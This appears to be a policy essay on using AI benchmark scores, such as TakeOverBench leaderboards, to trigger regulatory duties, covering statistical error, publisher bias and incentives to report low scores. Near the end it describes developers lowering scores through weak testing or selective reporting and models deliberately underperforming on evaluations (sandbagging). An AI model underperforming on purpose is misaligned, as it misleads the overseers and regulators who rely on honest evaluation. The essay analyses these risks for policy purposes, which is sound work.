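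A general capability score can help determine when a model needs thorough evaluation for dangerous capabilities. *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from METR, lets a company rely on low-cost evaluations while its models stay below a general capability threshold and requires thorough ones once they cross it. This saves effort on weak chatbots but could miss dangerous capabilities in a specialised model, such as one trained on genomes.

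Naver, a South Korean company, plans to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. A sixfold increase is impossible on a benchmark where a model already scores 20%, which may be why Naver suggests computing power as an indicator.

*Comparing developers* requires scores that are accurate relative to one another. If a weak harness lowers every model's score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same, but if it lowers only one company's scores, that company's models look less capable than they are. Either error could make a model wrongly appear to fall below a fixed legal limit.

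The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six areas. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and Mistral came last even though its home region has some of the strictest AI laws. A government choosing a supplier could reasonably ask Mistral about its safety practices, but it should not conclude that Mistral's models are the most dangerous, because a careless company may have a fairly weak model.

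*Triggering a legal duty* is the most demanding use, because a company whose model reaches the limit faces costs that a company just below it avoids. Chance alone can put a model on the wrong side. Suppose a law applied to any model that solved at least half of a test's 40 tasks in one attempt, and every task was equally hard. A model with a true success rate of 45% would still reach the limit about 32% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 55% would miss it about 21% of the time. More tasks and repeated runs would reduce these errors, but they would not help if the test had little to do with the harm, as with a general chemistry test in a law on chemical weapons.

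Some existing rules avoid a single decisive score. The AI Act relies mainly on computing power, which is a crude measure of danger but easier to verify, and the Code of Practice uses light tests to prompt fuller ones. Lawmakers who want a benchmark score to trigger a legal duty directly would need better evidence than any of the leaderboards currently provides.

### When a low score pays

A company gains by scoring high on an ordinary leaderboard, so the usual worry is that it will train its models for the test. A reader commenting on the announcement of TakeOverBench asked why careless companies would not do this with the site's benchmarks, put the chance that they would at 73%, and offered to bet on either side.

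Otto gave three reasons why he thinks the site would make little difference. Many of the benchmarks test dangerous but not very profitable capabilities, such as work related to biological weapons, and he thinks companies mostly pursue profit. Companies already train for the profitable benchmarks, such as METR's time horizon. And the site only collects existing benchmarks, so a company could train for them anyway. He thinks creating new benchmarks for economically valuable skills is much worse, because companies will train for those and may bring a takeover closer.

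His last reason is the strongest, though a page that attracts attention can make an existing test more tempting to train for. His first is convincing for virology but less convincing for several other rows. Companies sell models that write software, do machine-learning research and find security flaws, so a high score on MLE-bench or Cybench is good advertising. If companies trained models for these tests, the scores could overstate the models' abilities on other tasks, and the site would raise false alarms.

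The incentive reverses when a high score brings duties. A company can then lower its score in at least three ways. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model knows less. It can train the model to refuse, which protects the public only as long as the refusals hold. Or it can test the model badly, with a weak harness or few attempts, which leaves the danger unchanged. A leaderboard that copied the result would show the same low score in all three cases.

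Selective reporting also becomes more tempting. In the 40-task example, the model with a true success rate of 55% scores below the limit about 21% of the time. If its developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the chance of escaping the duty would rise to about 51%, without anyone falsifying a result.

This is why the Code of Practice requires strong elicitation, and why a regulator's power to run its own tests is valuable. Some companies have made similar commitments. OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available agent software, and to treat the result as a lower bound. Magic's policy leaves its benchmark tests to its own engineering team, possibly with outside advisers. That is acceptable as an internal early warning, but would be a poor arrangement if the result decided whether the company could release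 its product.

Models could also have an incentive to score low. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, but it found no evidence of them doing so unprompted in its tests of models released up to October 2025. If a model learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions, it might underperform, and an honest company could unknowingly report a falsely low score.

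### The interests of the publishers

TakeOverBench's owners also have an interest in the outcome, because both campaign on the dangers of AI. Otto describes the site as tracking progress towards "the end of human control", which assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. A rising line helps both groups' campaigns, whether it reflects more dangerous models or better test software.

The evidence of bias in the numbers is weaker. The owners copy scores that others produced, so outsiders can check them. The owners made their own page less alarming when they changed the time-horizon scale. They later failed to add METR's newer results, which also made AI look less capable than it was. People slanting the data would probably not have made these errors. The owners' interest shows more in the labels and framing, such as when they present a forecasting test as a measure of political strategy.

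Other publishers have different interests. SecureBio advises at least one company whose safeguards it could be asked to judge, and Concordia AI has written a framework with a developer in the industry it monitors. Both need good relations with companies, which could make them reluctant to publish harsh results. A campaign group risks less by offending a company, but the company can more easily dismiss the group's page.

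A publisher's motives matter little when a government uses a collection only to decide where to look, as long as the sources are open. They matter more when a government compares developers, because the choice of tests can favour one company over another. If a score had legal consequences, neither a campaign group nor a company's partner should produce it, because either could have a stake in the result.
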